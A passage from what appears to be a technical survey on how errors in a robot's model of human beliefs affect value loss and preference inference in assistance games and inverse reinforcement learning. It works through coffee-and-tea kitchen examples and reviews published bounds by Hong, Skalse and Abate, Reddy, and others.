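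|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ εR_max / (2(1−γ)(1−γ+γε/2))

The new bound has also been proved tight, with an example that is easy to adapt to human actions. Suppose a coffee machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until the woman unplugs it for good. In the robot's model she never does, but in reality she does so with probability 0.05 at each step, so ε is 0.1. At γ = 0.9 the model predicts a value of 10, but the real value is 6.55. The difference of 3.45 is exactly the new bound, whereas the old bound is 5. For a single policy, the new bound stays below the largest possible value unless the model and the person have no action in common. The bound on value loss is twice as large, so at γ = 0.9 it still reaches the largest possible value, and guarantees nothing, when ε is about 0.18. With the old bound, this happens when ε is 0.1.

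The definition of ε is also stricter than necessary, because it takes the largest error over all histories, including ones that never occur. An average error would be enough if it covered the histories that arise under π* as well as those that arise under π̂. The robot may have no data on the histories under π*. For example, if it always makes tea, it has no record of how she behaves when somebody offers her coffee.

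The two-cupboard kitchen has only one step, so γ is effectively 0 and the bound is just ε. With the true q at 0.9, ε is 1.6|q − q̂|. At q̂ = 0.5 the bound is 0.64, which equals the jump in value loss at that point. In the robot's model, fetching coffee after a walk to the left (and tea after a walk to the right) earns 0.5, and so does the opposite rule. The first rule actually earns 0.82 and the second 0.18, so the robot underrates one by 0.32 and overrates the other by 0.32. Both errors equal ε/2, the most the argument allows, so no smaller constant would work for every problem. The bound is loose away from the jump. At q̂ = 0.51 it allows a loss of 0.62 when there is none, and at q̂ = 0 it allows 1.44, more than the whole reward.

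### From wrong beliefs to wrong predictions

To work out how much value an error in the belief model can lose, one also needs to know how much that error can change the predicted actions. The L1 distance between the real and modelled probabilities of the human's beliefs limits the prediction error ε, but this limit doesn't help with beliefs that come in degrees. If she thinks there is a 51% chance that the coffee is on the left, and the robot is certain that she puts it at 49%, these count as two different beliefs, so the distance is 2, the maximum.

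A better measure for such cases is how far the error moves the values she assigns to her actions. Suppose it moves none of them by more than η. A Boltzmann-rational person's action probabilities then move by at most βη in L1 distance. To see why, change the values gradually from the real ones to the modelled ones. At each moment, probability shifts between actions at a rate of β times the average distance of the individual changes from their mean. All the changes lie between −η and η, so that average is at most η. Together with the bound on value loss this gives

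value loss ≤ βηR_max / (1−γ)²

Suppose the woman wants coffee and thinks it is in the left cupboard with probability p, with the tea in the other cupboard. Walking left is worth p to her and walking right is worth 1 − p. If p is 0.5 and the robot thinks it is 0.6, η is 0.1. With β at about 2.2, she walks left 50% of the time and the robot predicts 61%, an L1 distance of 0.22, which is almost exactly βη. If p is 0.9 and the robot thinks it is 1, she walks left 85% of the time and the robot predicts 90%. The distance is then only 0.09, because she strongly favors left at either value of p.

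### Small belief errors with large effects

The limit βη is useful only if β is moderate. Let p be 0.49 and the robot's estimate 0.51, and set β to 100, so that she reliably acts on even a slight difference in value. When she wants coffee, she walks left 12% of the time, but the robot predicts 88%. It fetches the wrong drink 88% of the time, while a robot with the right p would fetch the right drink 88% of the time. The belief error of 0.02 therefore reduces the value obtained by 0.76. At a β of 2.2, the same error also leads the robot to the wrong rule, but the loss is only 0.02 because her walks are close to random.

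Lazarski and Fisac analyse the limit of infinite β, where any error that puts the robot's estimate on the wrong side of p = 0.5 loses the entire reward. A small error about the human's beliefs can therefore do more damage the more consistently she acts on them.

The values themselves can also jump, even when β is moderate, as in a block-building task from Lazarski and Fisac. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to make one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. Two blocks already stand in a stack. The next block can go on top or at the side if she wants an L, but it has to go at the side if she wants the other shape. The robot initially gives the other shape a probability of b. It assumes that she works alone and always takes a best action, choosing with equal probability among equally good ones. When she puts a block at the side, the robot raises its probability for the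 other shape to 2b/(1+b), which is above 1/2 only if b is above 1/3. If b is below 1/3, the robot completes an L whatever she does.

Lazarski and Fisac use the example to show that such a robot can be impossible to correct, but it also shows how the value of her action depends on what she thinks the robot believes. Suppose the other shape is worth 1 to her and an L is worth 0, β is 5, and she takes the robot's response into account. If she thinks b is 0.35, the side is the only move that works, and she chooses it 99% of the time. If she thinks b is 0.32, neither move works, and she chooses at random. If the robot thinks her estimate is 0.32 when it is really 0.35, this error of 0.03 about her belief causes an error of 0.99 in predicting her action. The formula βη still holds, but η is now 1.

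Such jumps are possible even though there is a limit on how fast optimal value can change with the robot's own belief. Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, prove that the optimal values at two beliefs differ by at most R_max/(1−γ) times the L1 distance between the beliefs. This bound doesn't rule out the jumps because optimal value is an average over everything the robot thinks possible, while the woman knows which possibility is real.

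In the kitchen example, let b be the probability the robot assigns to her wanting coffee when it fetches a drink. The robot's expected reward is the larger of b and 1 − b, which has a kink at b = 1/2 but no jump. Her actual reward jumps from 0 to 1 as b rises past 1/2 if she wants coffee, and from 1 to 0 if she wants tea. These jumps cancel in the robot's average at the threshold, which is why it is willing to switch drinks there. She wants only one of the drinks, so her own reward still jumps.

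If the robot chose its actions by a Boltzmann rule, as one of the robots in Lazarski and Fisac's analysis does, the jump would become a slope. The slope gets steeper the more reliably the robot picks the action it thinks best, so the robot would have to choose worse actions on purpose to make the human easier to predict.

### When more data makes things worse

If the robot watches n actions before making a single decision, the real and predicted sequences can diverge at any of them, so the bound on value loss grows from εR_max to roughly nεR_max. Observing more actions weakens the guarantee because the model can be wrong about each one.

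Suppose the woman always wants the same drink, but someone rearranges the kitchen every night, so each morning there is a 0.9 chance, independent of other mornings, that she has the cupboards mixed up. The robot thinks this chance is 0.3, and it watches for ten days without fetching anything. If she wants coffee, she walks left 82% of the time. The robot expects a coffee drinker to walk left 34% of the time and a tea drinker 66%, so it treats each walk left as evidence for tea. In ten typical days she walks left 8.2 times and right 1.8 times, and each of the 6.4 extra walks left multiplies the odds of tea by 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. By the end the robot is about 98.6% sure she wants tea.

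The loss from the robot's mistake also grows over time, from 0.64 after one day to 0.83 after three and 0.98 after ten. The loss reaches 0.98 because, after ten days, the robot with the right model is correct 99% of the time and the robot with the wrong model is correct 1% of the time.

A robot with q̂ = 0.7 is wrong about her too, but it expects coffee drinkers to go left 66% of the time and tea drinkers 34%, so its errors don't change which drink looks more likely. With equal priors, it makes the same choice as a robot with the right model after any number of days, so it loses no value. Its ε is 0.32, so nε exceeds 1 from the fourth day and the bound becomes vacuous. In general, Bayes' rule with a wrong model settles on the preference whose predictions are closest, in KL divergence, to what the person really does, so more data hurts unless that is the person's real preference, in which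 case it helps.

Errors need not accumulate like this when the hidden quantity keeps changing. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (Russo, Metelli and Restelli, 2025) studies an agent that must learn how a hidden state changes. It assumes that the state can move from any value to any other in a single step, partly because the error in the agent's belief can then be bounded in terms of the error in its model of those changes. Old evidence affects the belief less over time, and so do old errors. A fixed preference violates this assumption. If the woman changed her favourite drink one night in ten, and the robot with q̂ = 0.3 allowed for that, it would never become more than about 90% sure that she preferred tea, even if she walked left every time.

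### The nearest published theorems

No published theorem appears to bound value loss in an assistance game directly by the error in the robot's belief model, though several papers come close. The simulation lemma, the doubling of its bound to compare two policies, and the βη limit for a Boltzmann-rational person are all standard. They are easy to combine, with a person who responds to history taking the place of the environment, but no single published source contains the full argument.

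Hoang and Low prove that the loss is linear in the error of "intention prediction", by which they mean predicting the probabilities of another agent's actions. Their agents are self-interested, such as a driverless car and a human driver at a crossing, and need not share a goal. The planning agent has a partial view of the world. If it plans n steps ahead, its loss is at most

2ε_p m R_max [γⁿ⁻¹ + (1/(1−γ)) (1 + 3γk/(1−γ))]

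where m is the number of actions open to the other agent and k is the number of different observations that the planner can receive. The error ε_p is the largest mistake about the probability of any single action in any state, so the L1 error can be up to m times as large. The theorem assumes that the other agent's behaviour depends only on the current state. That excludes a person who learns or remembers, unless the state includes her memory.

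The constants in their bound are large. One set of their test games had three actions, eight observations and a discount factor of 0.95. For a problem of that size with rewards between 0 and R_max, the bound is smaller than the largest possible total reward only if the planner predicts every action probability to within about 0.0004. The history argument also applies to their setting and gives a bound about 46 times smaller. Their bound is larger because they track the planner's belief through each update and add up the errors over every possible observation.

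Hoang and Low also show that if another agent is nearly certain of the true state and the world is nearly predictable, the values it gives its actions are close to those of an agent that sees everything. The less informed agent treats the planner's moves as random noise, so no threshold in the planner's behaviour can make its values jump. They only conjecture that its choices will be close as well. Their agents always take a best action (unlimited β), so close values do not guarantee close choices.

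Hoang and Low's experiments show how much a planner can lose by wrongly assuming what another agent sees. In zero-sum games against an opponent that saw everything, a rival planner that assumed the opponent had a partial view scored −37.88 on average. Their planner, which assumes that the opponent sees everything, scored 24.67. It could also look further ahead, but it still scored 15.18 when limited to one step. Against an opponent with a partial view, its assumption was wrong, but it still scored higher than the rival planner, 17.43 to 13.33. These losses would probably differ in size with a person who wants help, because that person, unlike an opponent in a zero-sum game, doesn't gain from the planner's mistakes.

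For a helper, the closest result is in Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues (2019), *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships*. A user has a "type", a list of numbers that fixes her preferences and behaviour, and the robot plays the best response to its estimate of that type. If the estimate is off by a distance d, the robot loses at most

dαr_max/(1−γ) + I√(2κd) r_max/(1−γ)²

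Here r_max is the largest reward, α measures how fast rewards change with type, κ measures how fast her action probabilities change with type (in KL divergence), and I measures how much her actions can affect the next state. A KL divergence of κd allows an L1 distance of up to √(2κd), so the second term is the basic bound multiplied by I. Because of the square root, halving that term requires an estimate four times as accurate.

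The human's type could include her beliefs as well as her preferences, but the theorem's conditions exclude the hard cases. Her behaviour must change smoothly with her type, and the robot must not influence what she does. The theorem also takes the estimate of her type as given. In the kitchen, her walk moves nothing, so I is 0, but mispredicting it can still reduce value by 0.64 because the walk is the robot's only clue to what she wants.

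Ghosh and colleagues tested their robots with 441 simulated users who collected fruit on a small grid. The estimate of a user's type was sometimes far from the true type, usually because users of different types behaved almost identically. Robots that adapted to the user still did much better in the worst case than robots that followed one fixed policy.

Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, bound loss directly in terms of the error in a model of human beliefs. Their algorithm chooses which test results a doctor sees, and she makes the diagnosis using her own idea of how much each test matters. The algorithm and the doctor both know that the goal is an accurate diagnosis, so this isn't an assistance game, and an error about her beliefs cannot lead the algorithm to the wrong goal.

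If a test's true weight is a and a doctor gives it a weight of h, showing her the result reduces her expected squared error by a² − (a − h)². In one example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the doctor gives them weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The first test is the most informative, but she overreacts to it so much that the algorithm should show her only the other two, which leaves an expected squared error of 0.0925. An algorithm that assumed she weighted every test correctly would show her all three, and the error would be 0.2525.

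The loss follows the same pattern as in the kitchen example. If the algorithm underestimates the true value of 0.8 but its estimate is at least 0.6, it leaves out the first test and loses nothing. Below 0.6, it includes the test and the loss jumps to 0.16. Noti and colleagues bound the loss from wrongly including a test by 2e|h − a| − e², where e is the size of the algorithm's error. When e is 0.2, the bound is 0.16, so it is also exact at the jump.

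Unlike the general bound, this one shrinks when the person is nearly right. An algorithm's error about the doctor's weight for a test reduces value by at most about 2e|h − a|, while an equal error about the true weight can reduce it by 2e|h|. If she roughly understands the test, an error about the true weight can therefore do more harm than an equal error about hers. When she learns from experience, the loss from misjudging how fast she learns is similarly limited by the square of her initial error, since someone who is almost right has little left to learn.

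Other results concern a different quantity or are weaker. Hong and colleagues prove a linear bound on the error in the inferred preferences, not on the reward the person ends up with. In *Multi-View Decision Processes*, Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017) study two agents that share a reward function but disagree about how the world works, and show how the agent with the correct model can steer the other. Experiments in a related preprint, *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), showed that an AI could be a useful helper without an accurate model of the human. This is possible whenever the AI's errors are too small to change what it does.

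## Errors about how the human thinks the world works

People are often wrong about what their own actions will do. The doctor in Noti and colleagues' 2025 example makes this mistake by overrating a test result, as does someone who expects a moving object to stop sooner than it will. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) cites a 1981 study by Caramazza, McCloskey and Green in which people's judgements about projectiles were closer to Aristotelian physics than to Newton's, because people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. People also overestimate their control over chance events, which psychologists call the illusion of control. Someone who gives orders to a robot may also be wrong about what the robot can do.

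Chan and colleagues model the illusion of control by raising the real probability of each outcome to a power n and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

Pₙ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a)ⁿ / Σₓ P(x | s, a)ⁿ

At n = 1, the person correctly judges how likely each outcome is. If a move really succeeds 80% of the time, a person with n = 2 thinks it succeeds 94% of the time. As n grows, she approaches the belief that outcomes are certain, and at n = 0 she thinks every possible outcome is equally likely.

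For example, a coffee machine might always work while the woman using it thinks it fails one time in ten. If a cup of coffee is worth θ to her, going without is worth 0, and β is 1, she presses the button with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.9θ)). A robot that assumes she knows the machine is reliable attributes all of her hesitation to how much she values coffee. If θ is 2, the robot infers 1.8, and observing her for longer only makes it more certain of 1.8.

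### Inferring what a person expects her actions to do

A robot cannot learn her picture of cause and effect by watching what happens after she acts, because that shows how the world really works. Reddy and colleagues instead work backwards from her choices. They use a version of the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and "soft" values:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], where V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

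Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that T is the real dynamics and solves for the reward R. In Reddy and colleagues' method, the robot first watches the person do tasks whose rewards it already knows, and infers the T she has in mind. Their algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, searches for a T and a set of Q-values that together make her actions as probable as possible, with a penalty wherever the Q-values violate the equation above. Once the robot has T, it can watch her do a new task and solve for the reward in the usual way.

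The robot can't infer T, her beliefs about what each action does, from a single known task. If it has only seen her walk to one place, a T in which every action leads straight to that place is consistent with whatever she did. Observing several tasks with different rewards rules this out, because the same T must explain her behavior in all of them. The algorithm can also assume that she expects each action to have the real effect of one of the available actions, though possibly the wrong one, as when she mixes up the left and right buttons.

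In a simulated grid, the standard method, which assumes that the person knows the real dynamics, failed to learn what she wanted. A robot that first learned her beliefs about the dynamics from separate practice tasks recovered her reward accurately. Another robot, which tried to learn her reward and beliefs together from the same behaviour, did better than chance but much worse than the robot with practice tasks, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

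Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as the known tasks, and the model of each player's beliefs had seven adjustable settings, such as engine power and game speed. The game was slower in the fitted model than in reality, and the players' commands would have been closer to optimal at that slower speed. For each command, a software assistant then inferred where the player expected the lander to go and chose the action that came closest to taking it there. With the assistant, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

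Reddy and colleagues take this success as a sign that the inferred beliefs were accurate, since nobody can check them directly. This is fairly weak evidence, because the assistant also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, and a slower lander is probably easier to fly whatever the player believes about gravity. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people might know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the real one is too hard to work through. Players would press the same buttons in either case, but only those with false beliefs would gain from being told the facts.

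An inferred belief model will always be somewhat wrong, but Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that such a model is often still useful. They simulated biased people in 20 small random environments and gave the robot a model of the person with the right type of bias but the wrong strength, for example the illusion of control with the wrong value of its strength parameter, n. In many cases, the robot still inferred preferences much better than one that treated the person as merely noisy.

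They also found that false beliefs can make behaviour more informative, if the robot models them correctly. In simulations with 30 observed steps, optimists, who overestimate the probability of outcomes they want, revealed the most about their preferences, followed by people with n = 0.1, who think they have almost no control. On an icy grid with a hole in it, a person with accurate beliefs may keep away from the hole regardless of which of two rewards she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she likes more, so the robot learns her preference.

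### How a tiny error can reverse an inference

In 2022, Hong and colleagues asked how much error in the inferred preference a given error in the human model can cause. Their robot acts on the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ.

Their first theorem is bad news. Take any environment with continuous actions, any set of observed actions, any human model and any ε > 0, however small. There is then a possible human whose behaviour differs from the model by a KL divergence of less than ε in every state and for every preference, and yet

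‖θ̂ − θ‖² > ½ × (the largest squared distance between any two preferences in Θ)

Hong and colleagues rule out the most obvious kind of unlucky data as the explanation for this by requiring every observed action to be the one with the highest probability density under the real human's policy.

Their example has a single decision. The person picks a number a between 0 and 1, and her reward is

r(a; θ) = a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ)

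The human likes low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The robot assumes she is Boltzmann-rational, which is true except when θ is below 0.001. In that case, she is a billion times more likely than the robot's model predicts to pick a number inside one extremely narrow window. If the window is very close to 1 and the robot sees her pick a number in it, the robot concludes that θ is near 1, when it is really near 0.

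The window can be arbitrarily narrow, which keeps the divergence small. If it is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹² wide, she picks a number inside it only one time in a thousand, and the KL divergence is about 0.02. So the observed action is "most likely" only in the sense that no other single point has a higher density. The chance of ten picks in a row landing in the window is 10⁻³⁰. This is much harder to do with a short list of actions, because making one action the most probable means moving substantial probability onto it.

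Hong and colleagues accept that the construction is adversarial. The person has to be wrong about exactly the actions the robot happens to see, and right about almost identical ones. People's false beliefs are rarely this selective. For example, someone who underestimates inertia does so for all similar throws.

### When the error stays in proportion

Their second theorem excludes such people by assumption, and gives an upper limit:

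E[‖θ̂ − θ‖²] ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence between real and predicted actions)

The weighted divergence is this average, taken over the states she really visits. The theorem assumes identifiability and strong log-concavity. Identifiability means that exactly one preference best explains the observed actions under the correct human model, and that this preference is the true one. This assumption excludes both ambiguity and misleading samples. Strong log-concavity means that, under both the real policy and the model, the log-probability of each action curves downwards as θ changes, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c.

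With unlimited data, the proof is short. The robot picks the θ with the lowest loss, where the loss is the average of −log(predicted probability) over what the person really does. No model can bring this below the entropy of her actions, which measures how random they are. At her true preference, the loss is above the entropy by exactly the average KL divergence. So the loss at the inferred preference is lower than at the true one by at most that amount. But strong log-concavity forces the loss to rise by at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ‖² between its minimum and the true preference, and the limit follows. (The published proof takes another route and slips in its last step, where it treats the actions as if the person had the inferred preference, but the limit itself survives.)

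In the coffee machine example, the real woman presses the button 85.8% of the time when θ is 2, while the robot's model predicts 88.1%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.0023. If θ can lie anywhere between −2.2 and 2.2, c is about 0.09 and the theorem limits the squared error to about 0.05. The real squared error is 0.2², or 0.04, which is close to the limit. But if θ can lie anywhere between −5 and 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the limit rises to 0.7. With no restriction on θ, c is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. This happens because someone who nearly always presses the button reveals little about whether coffee is worth 5 or 10 to her.

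Hong and colleagues describe log-concavity as a natural property of many policies. If a person already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the value of chocolate won't make her switch to vanilla. They give a counterexample, a three-by-three grid in which "up" is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. As written, the assumption is stronger than the chocolate example suggests. It must hold in every state, so it fails if there is even one state where her choice doesn't depend on what she wants. The short proof needs the curvature only on average over the states she visits, which is much easier to satisfy.

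For false beliefs about dynamics they add a corollary. Let Δ_P be the largest L1 distance between the next-state probabilities she believes in and those the robot thinks she believes in. Then

average KL divergence ≤ 2|A| R_max Δ_P / (1−γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions and no reward is larger than R_max in size. With five actions, R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 1,000 × Δ_P. To limit the squared preference error, one still has to multiply by 2/c.

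With these numbers, the KL divergence can never exceed about 22. The corollary's bound is 1,000 times Δ_P, so it guarantees nothing once Δ_P is above 0.022. For an event with two outcomes, Δ_P reaches that level when the robot's estimate of the probability the human assigns to the event is off by about one percentage point.

Small errors allow a tighter limit on the KL divergence. Under the same conditions, the false dynamics change the value she puts on any action by at most η = 90 × Δ_P. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, the KL divergence is at most η²/2, or 4,050 × Δ_P². At Δ_P = 0.01, this limit is 0.4, compared with 10 from the corollary. Because it depends on the square of Δ_P, halving the error about her beliefs also halves the limit on the preference error. Under the corollary, the limit on the preference error would fall by only about 30%.

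### The gridworld and Lunar Lander experiments

Hong and colleagues then tested whether the effects of ordinary biases are closer to those in the second theorem or the first. In three simulated eight-by-four grids, a person could walk to a distant goal worth θ or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Lava squares trapped her with no reward. She had a 30% chance of moving in a direction she hadn't chosen, but she underestimated this chance, while the robot assumed she knew the true chance. The more she underestimated it, the more she preferred the risky walk to the goal. The error in the inferred θ grew with the divergence between her real policy and the robot's model of it, but less than proportionally. In one grid, the same error about her beliefs did more harm than in the others. The divergence was also larger in that grid, so it predicted the harm better than Δ_P did.

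However, the design kept the possible errors small. The true θ was 3, and the robot considered only values between 1 and 4. An overconfident person who heads for the goal looks to the robot like someone who values it highly, but the robot could overestimate θ by at most 1, even if the theory allowed a much larger error. The robot also had the person's exact long-run behaviour instead of a sample.

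In Lunar Lander, the unknown preference was the position of the landing pad. One simulated pilot was wrong about how much sideways acceleration a unit of power gives, and another had not finished learning to fly. Small divergences again went with small errors in the inferred position.

The most realistic test used ten human demonstrators, whom Hong and colleagues recruited at least partly from their own lab. They trained a single policy to imitate the ten people's pooled flights. This policy did not properly account for gravity and often crashed before it had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues then treated it as the real human and gave the robot a series of models of the human, ranging from a near-optimal pilot to the imitation policy itself, with mixtures in between. As the mixture came closer to the imitation policy, the inferred pad position became more accurate, and no small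 error in the model produced a large error in the result.

This is encouraging, but it's an easy test. Mixing in more of the right answer is bound to reduce the divergence, but a researcher improving a human model in practice has no such guarantee. She might get gravity right and make the error about thrust worse. Averaging ten people into one policy also removes their individual quirks, which an error like the one in the first theorem would have to come from.

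### The case that inverse reinforcement learning is fragile

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They worked out exactly when a robot can misunderstand human behaviour and still infer a reward with the same best policies as the true one. A robot that assumes Boltzmann-rationality succeeds if the person takes every action at least occasionally and, in every state, takes the best actions most often, but a robot that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error.

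The condition has to hold whatever the person wants, and it fails when the person has false beliefs about dynamics. Suppose the woman with the coffee machine can have juice instead, which is worth 1.9 to her. She thinks pressing the button is worth 0.9θ. If θ is between 1.9 and 2.11, coffee is better but she usually takes juice, and the robot infers that she prefers juice. For any other θ, her usual choice is the right one. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4, the false belief causes harm in about 5% of cases, and the loss is never more than 0.21 a cup. By Skalse and Abate's standard, one such case is still enough to make the robot's model not robust.

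In 2022, Skalse and Abate required the inferred reward to have exactly the right best policies, and expected nearly correct dynamics to give nearly correct results. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they dropped this requirement and found that the problem remained. They measured the difference between two rewards with STARC, a distance that compares how the rewards rank policies. To compute it, they remove every part of each reward that doesn't affect the ranking, rescale what is left to length 1, and halve the distance between the results. STARC is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that makes all policies equally good is 0.5 away from any reward that doesn't. They proved that any error about dynamics, however small, rules out a guarantee that the distance between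 the inferred and true rewards stays below 0.5. This holds for all the standard models of human behaviour.

Their example is a floor that may be slippery. On a dry floor, a step to the right goes right. On a slippery floor, it goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and steps in other directions slip in the same way. Here are two rewards that fit their description:

| Direction of actual movement | Reward A | Reward B |
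|---|---|---|
| straight right | 3 | −3 |
| diagonally right | 0 | 3 |
| straight left | −3 | 3 |
| diagonally left | 0 | −3 |
| straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

If the woman thinks the floor is slippery, a step to the right is worth 1 to her on average under either reward, A or B, a step to the left is worth −1, and a step up or down is worth 0, so she behaves the same way under both. But on a dry floor, A favours stepping right and B favours stepping left. The distance between them is 1, so any reward the robot infers is at least 0.5 away from one of them. The argument holds however slippery she thinks the floor is, because a similar pair of rewards can be constructed for any difference between the floor she imagines and the real one.

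Even if the robot knew exactly what the human believed about the floor, it could not tell from her behaviour whether A or B was the true reward. The problem in this example is missing information, which a better model of her beliefs can't supply. The robot would need to see her walk on a floor she knew to be dry, or be told which way she likes to move.

### Where the two analyses part

Much of the disagreement is about which preferences are possible. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the robot knows all of the reward except one number, such as the worth of the goal or the position of the pad, so a pair like A and B cannot arise. Skalse and Abate mostly allow any reward. They acknowledge that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set includes the true reward. Ruling out rewards that depend on where a step ends up removes A and B, but other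 pairs remain, because one can still add bonuses and penalties that cancel under the dynamics the human believes in but not under the real ones.

The two analyses also measure different things. Suppose coffee is worth 0.01 more to someone than tea, and a robot infers that tea is worth 0.01 more. The squared error in the difference is 0.0004, and the mistake makes her 0.01 worse off. But the STARC distance is 1, the maximum, because the robot has her ranking backwards. With β = 1 she picks coffee 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time, so a tiny error in the human model is enough for the robot to mistake one preference for the other. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous model of behaviour has this weakness. Excluding people whose rewards are small doesn't help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of parts that don't affect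 behaviour.

STARC is well justified because it limits the harm from acting on the wrong reward to a share of the gap between the best and worst outcomes for the human, which a squared error in parameters does not do. But when that gap is very small, even a large share of it is little harm. If a helper's mistakes matter in proportion to the harm they do, the nearly indifferent coffee drinker is not a worrying case, but the slippery floor is, because the stakes there can be arbitrarily large.

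Finally, Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every reward, while Hong and colleagues' upper limit concerns one true preference and averages over the states the person visits. Skalse and Abate discuss a more probabilistic version of their analysis, in which the robot only has to succeed for a set of likely rewards. They also object, fairly, that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and leave the meaning of strong log-concavity largely unexamined. Still, the coffee machine example shows that a model can fail the worst-case standard and do almost no harm on average. A designer who has a short list of unknowns and a reasonable prior over them is closer to Hong and colleagues' setting.

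### Why a new environment removes the protection

The bound on value loss from prediction error implies that, in a fixed environment, a robot that predicts a person well cannot lose much value by planning with its model of her. Hong and colleagues' first theorem shows that a robot can predict a person almost perfectly and still misunderstand her almost completely. These results are compatible because the bound averages over everything the person might do, while the theorem concerns one set of observations.

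In the number-picking example, a person with θ below 0.001 picks from the narrow window one time in a thousand. If the robot's response earns a reward between 0 and 1, misreading that pick lowers the expected reward by at most 0.001. The prediction error ε is about 0.002, and the bound allows a loss of 0.002. If every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the expected loss is at most one millionth. The loss is this small because the robot rarely makes the mistake, even though the preference it then infers is as wrong as it could be.

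This protection ends when the robot uses the inferred preference in a different situation. In the first version of the coffee machine example, the alternative is to go without coffee. The robot infers a θ of 1.8 when the true value is 2, but it would bring coffee with either value, so nobody loses anything. It even predicts her perfectly from then on, because its errors about her preference and her belief cancel out. A θ of 1.8 with a machine she trusts gives the same probabilities as a θ of 2 with a machine she thinks fails one time in ten.

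Suppose the robot moves to an office where it must order either coffee or juice, and it knows that juice is worth 1.9 to the human. It orders juice, although coffee would have been worth 0.1 more to her, so she loses 100 over a thousand cups. The bound for the first kitchen doesn't cover this loss, because none of the policies it compares involve juice. The errors also stop cancelling if the office has a machine she rightly trusts. She will press its button 88% of the time, but the robot will expect 86%.

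If the designers know about the office in advance, they can include it in the planning problem as a later stage. The bound then applies again, but it includes all the rewards at stake in the office. Designers usually don't know, so Hong and colleagues bound the error in the preference instead of the loss in performance. Skalse and Abate prove that, even when the robot's model of the person is correct, none of the standard models can guarantee the correct optimal policies under every possible change of dynamics. A change in where the task starts doesn't cause this problem.

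### Instructions based on a wrong idea of the robot

A person who tells a robot what to do may be wrong about the robot. In the main example in *Goal Alignment*, someone asks a household robot to make tea and explains that it should fetch the ladder, climb up to the good tea leaves, and brew them. The robot can't climb ladders. If it takes the request to make tea literally, it will use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

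The robot does better if it has a model of what the human believes about it. It runs her plan in that model and looks at the outcome: there is tea, it contains good leaves, the ladder is by the cupboard, and the robot has used the ladder. What she wants must be in this list, so the robot can ignore everything else. It can achieve everything on the list except using the ladder, and once she confirms that she doesn't care whether it does that, it can get the good leaves another way. Asking her whether she wants anything else would probably not work, because she cannot imagine making tea without water and so would never think to mention it.

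The 2023 experiments used 25 standard planning problems. In 13 of them, the robot didn't need to ask any questions because it could achieve everything the simulated person expected. In problems about stacking blocks, it had to ask about nearly every item on the list. The researchers created the false beliefs by deleting some of the conditions and side effects of the robot's actions, so every simulated person overestimated the robot. The tests don't cover people who underestimate the robot, who might leave out things they would have liked but thought impossible.

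Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, apply the same idea to people who write reward functions. A supervisor wants a robot to reach a safe state and not an unsafe one. Each state has its own switch, but she has mixed up which is which, so any reward that looks right to her will make the robot press the wrong switch. They conclude that it can be a mistake to look for her one true reward, because the outcome she expects is what stays the same between her picture of the world and reality. The example depends on the robot being unable to act once it reaches an end state, which means that, under their definition of reward, she can only reward pressing a switch. If she could reward the safe state itself, the same reward would work in both her picture and reality.

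Mechergui and Sreedharan's robot treats the reward a person wrote as evidence about the outcome she had in mind. It finds all the best policies for the task in its model of her beliefs. She can't have meant to forbid a state that any of these policies passes through, and any state she requires must lie on all of them. This leaves a list of states she might forbid and a list of states she might require. The robot asks her about these states only when it can't avoid every state on the first list and reach every state on the second in the real world. On grids of up to 12 by 12 squares, it asked 1.4 to 14.3 questions on average. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as a clue to the true one, violated 0.9 to 6 of the person's expectations on average. It could not ask questions, so the comparison favours Mechergui and Sreedharan's method.

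Both methods assume that the robot knows the person's beliefs exactly. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that a robot could first learn these beliefs with a method like that of Reddy and colleagues, but this would leave some error, and Mechergui and Sreedharan's guarantees don't allow for any. Suppose the robot wrongly thinks the person believes there is only one kind of tea in the kitchen. When it runs her plan in this model, the quality of the leaves doesn't appear in the list of things she might want. The robot uses the poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard and has no reason to ask her about them.

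## Errors about what the human believes has happened

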